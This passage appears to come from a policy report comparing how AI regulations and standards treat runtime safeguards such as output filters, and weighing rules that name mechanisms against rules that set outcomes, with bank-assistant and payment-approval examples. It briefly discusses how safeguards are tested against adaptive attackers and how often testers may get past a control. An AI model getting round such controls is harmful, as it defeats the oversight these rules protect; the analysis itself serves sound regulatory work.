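| NIST's AI overlays | Users of SP 800-53 | Unfinished; filtering is a candidate | Unfinished |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Any organisation | Optional | None required |
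| ETSI EN 304 223 | Organisations that claim to meet it | Controls on API attacks required; output filter not named | Tests, logs and documentation required |
| EU AI Act and Code | Providers of the most advanced models | Mitigation required; filtering optional | Framework and model reports required under the Code |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Only if the developer's own framework promises one | Published framework and incident reports |
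| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Not required | Published framework and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Not required | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| OCC framework | Examiners of US national banks | Suggested | Suggested |

SP 800-53 comes closest to requiring a particular runtime control, but its access rules are not specific to AI. The texts written for AI mostly leave the choice of mechanism to the organisation.

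### Naming mechanisms or stating outcomes

A regulator can require a mechanism, such as an output filter, or an outcome, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers. Suppose two banks have to stop their assistants from recommending shares. The first installs a filter but sets its threshold so high that it stops only 3% of recommendations. The second has no filter, but its assistant can return only answers that staff have approved in advance, none of which recommends shares. Only the first bank would comply with a rule that requires a filter, and only the second would comply with a rule that limits the number of recommendations.

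Rules that specify mechanisms can also become outdated. If a 2025 law had required separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, as Anthropic used at the time, Anthropic might have needed the law changed before it could use its much more efficient 2026 design. The EU Code tries to avoid this problem by recognising companies that achieve equal or better safety through other, more efficient means.

Outcomes are harder to verify than specific controls. An inspector can send a dummy card number through a bank's assistant and learn within minutes whether a filter masks it. To verify a strict limit on how often the assistant recommends shares, reviewers would have to read tens of thousands of answers, and the result would still not cover attackers who adapt.

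Regulators cannot wait for enough catastrophic harms to measure how often they occur, so they have to rely on tests and on the developer's argument that the risk is acceptable. As a result, a law meant to prevent harm can end up mostly regulating documents. The EU Code reduces this problem by requiring external evaluators in many cases, but the company still sets the standard its model has to meet.

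Rules that name a mechanism are also easier for organisations without much expertise to follow. A small lender required to make its assistant "appropriately safe" may not know where to start. If the rule is to hold every payment above a limit until an employee approves it, an ordinary programmer can write the code.

Which approach is better depends on whether software can enforce the rule exactly. For payments, a regulator could require human approval above a limit and a design in which no payment can bypass the check. An inspector can verify this by reading the code and tracing every route to the payment system. To show by random testing that fewer than one in a million payments bypass the check, an inspector would need to test about three million payments without a failure.

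When a rule depends on what an answer means, the regulator should set limits on how often a control may miss a violation or wrongly block an answer, and have independent testers measure both rates. "Sufficiently robust" is too vague unless someone specifies the testers' skill, time and access, and how often they may get past the control.

A regulator can also combine the two approaches. It could require each bank to check every answer before a customer reads it, let the bank choose the method, and set maximum error rates. The second bank's list of approved answers would then be acceptable, and the first bank would have to lower its threshold or find a better filter.
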